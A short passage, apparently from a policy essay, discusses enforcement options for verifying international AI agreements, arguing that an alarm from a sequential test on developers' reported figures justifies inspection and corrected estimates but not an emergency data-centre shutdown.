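*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also lists emergency shutdowns of data centres, partial penalties and more intrusive checks, such as direct inspection of the developer's code. An alarm from a sequential test would not justify a shutdown, because it shows at most that past figures were too low, not that there is an immediate danger. Penalties should depend on what the inspectors find in the records. If they find that the regulator's estimate was wrong, the regulator should correct it for every affected developer, recalculate the old residuals and restart the tests.
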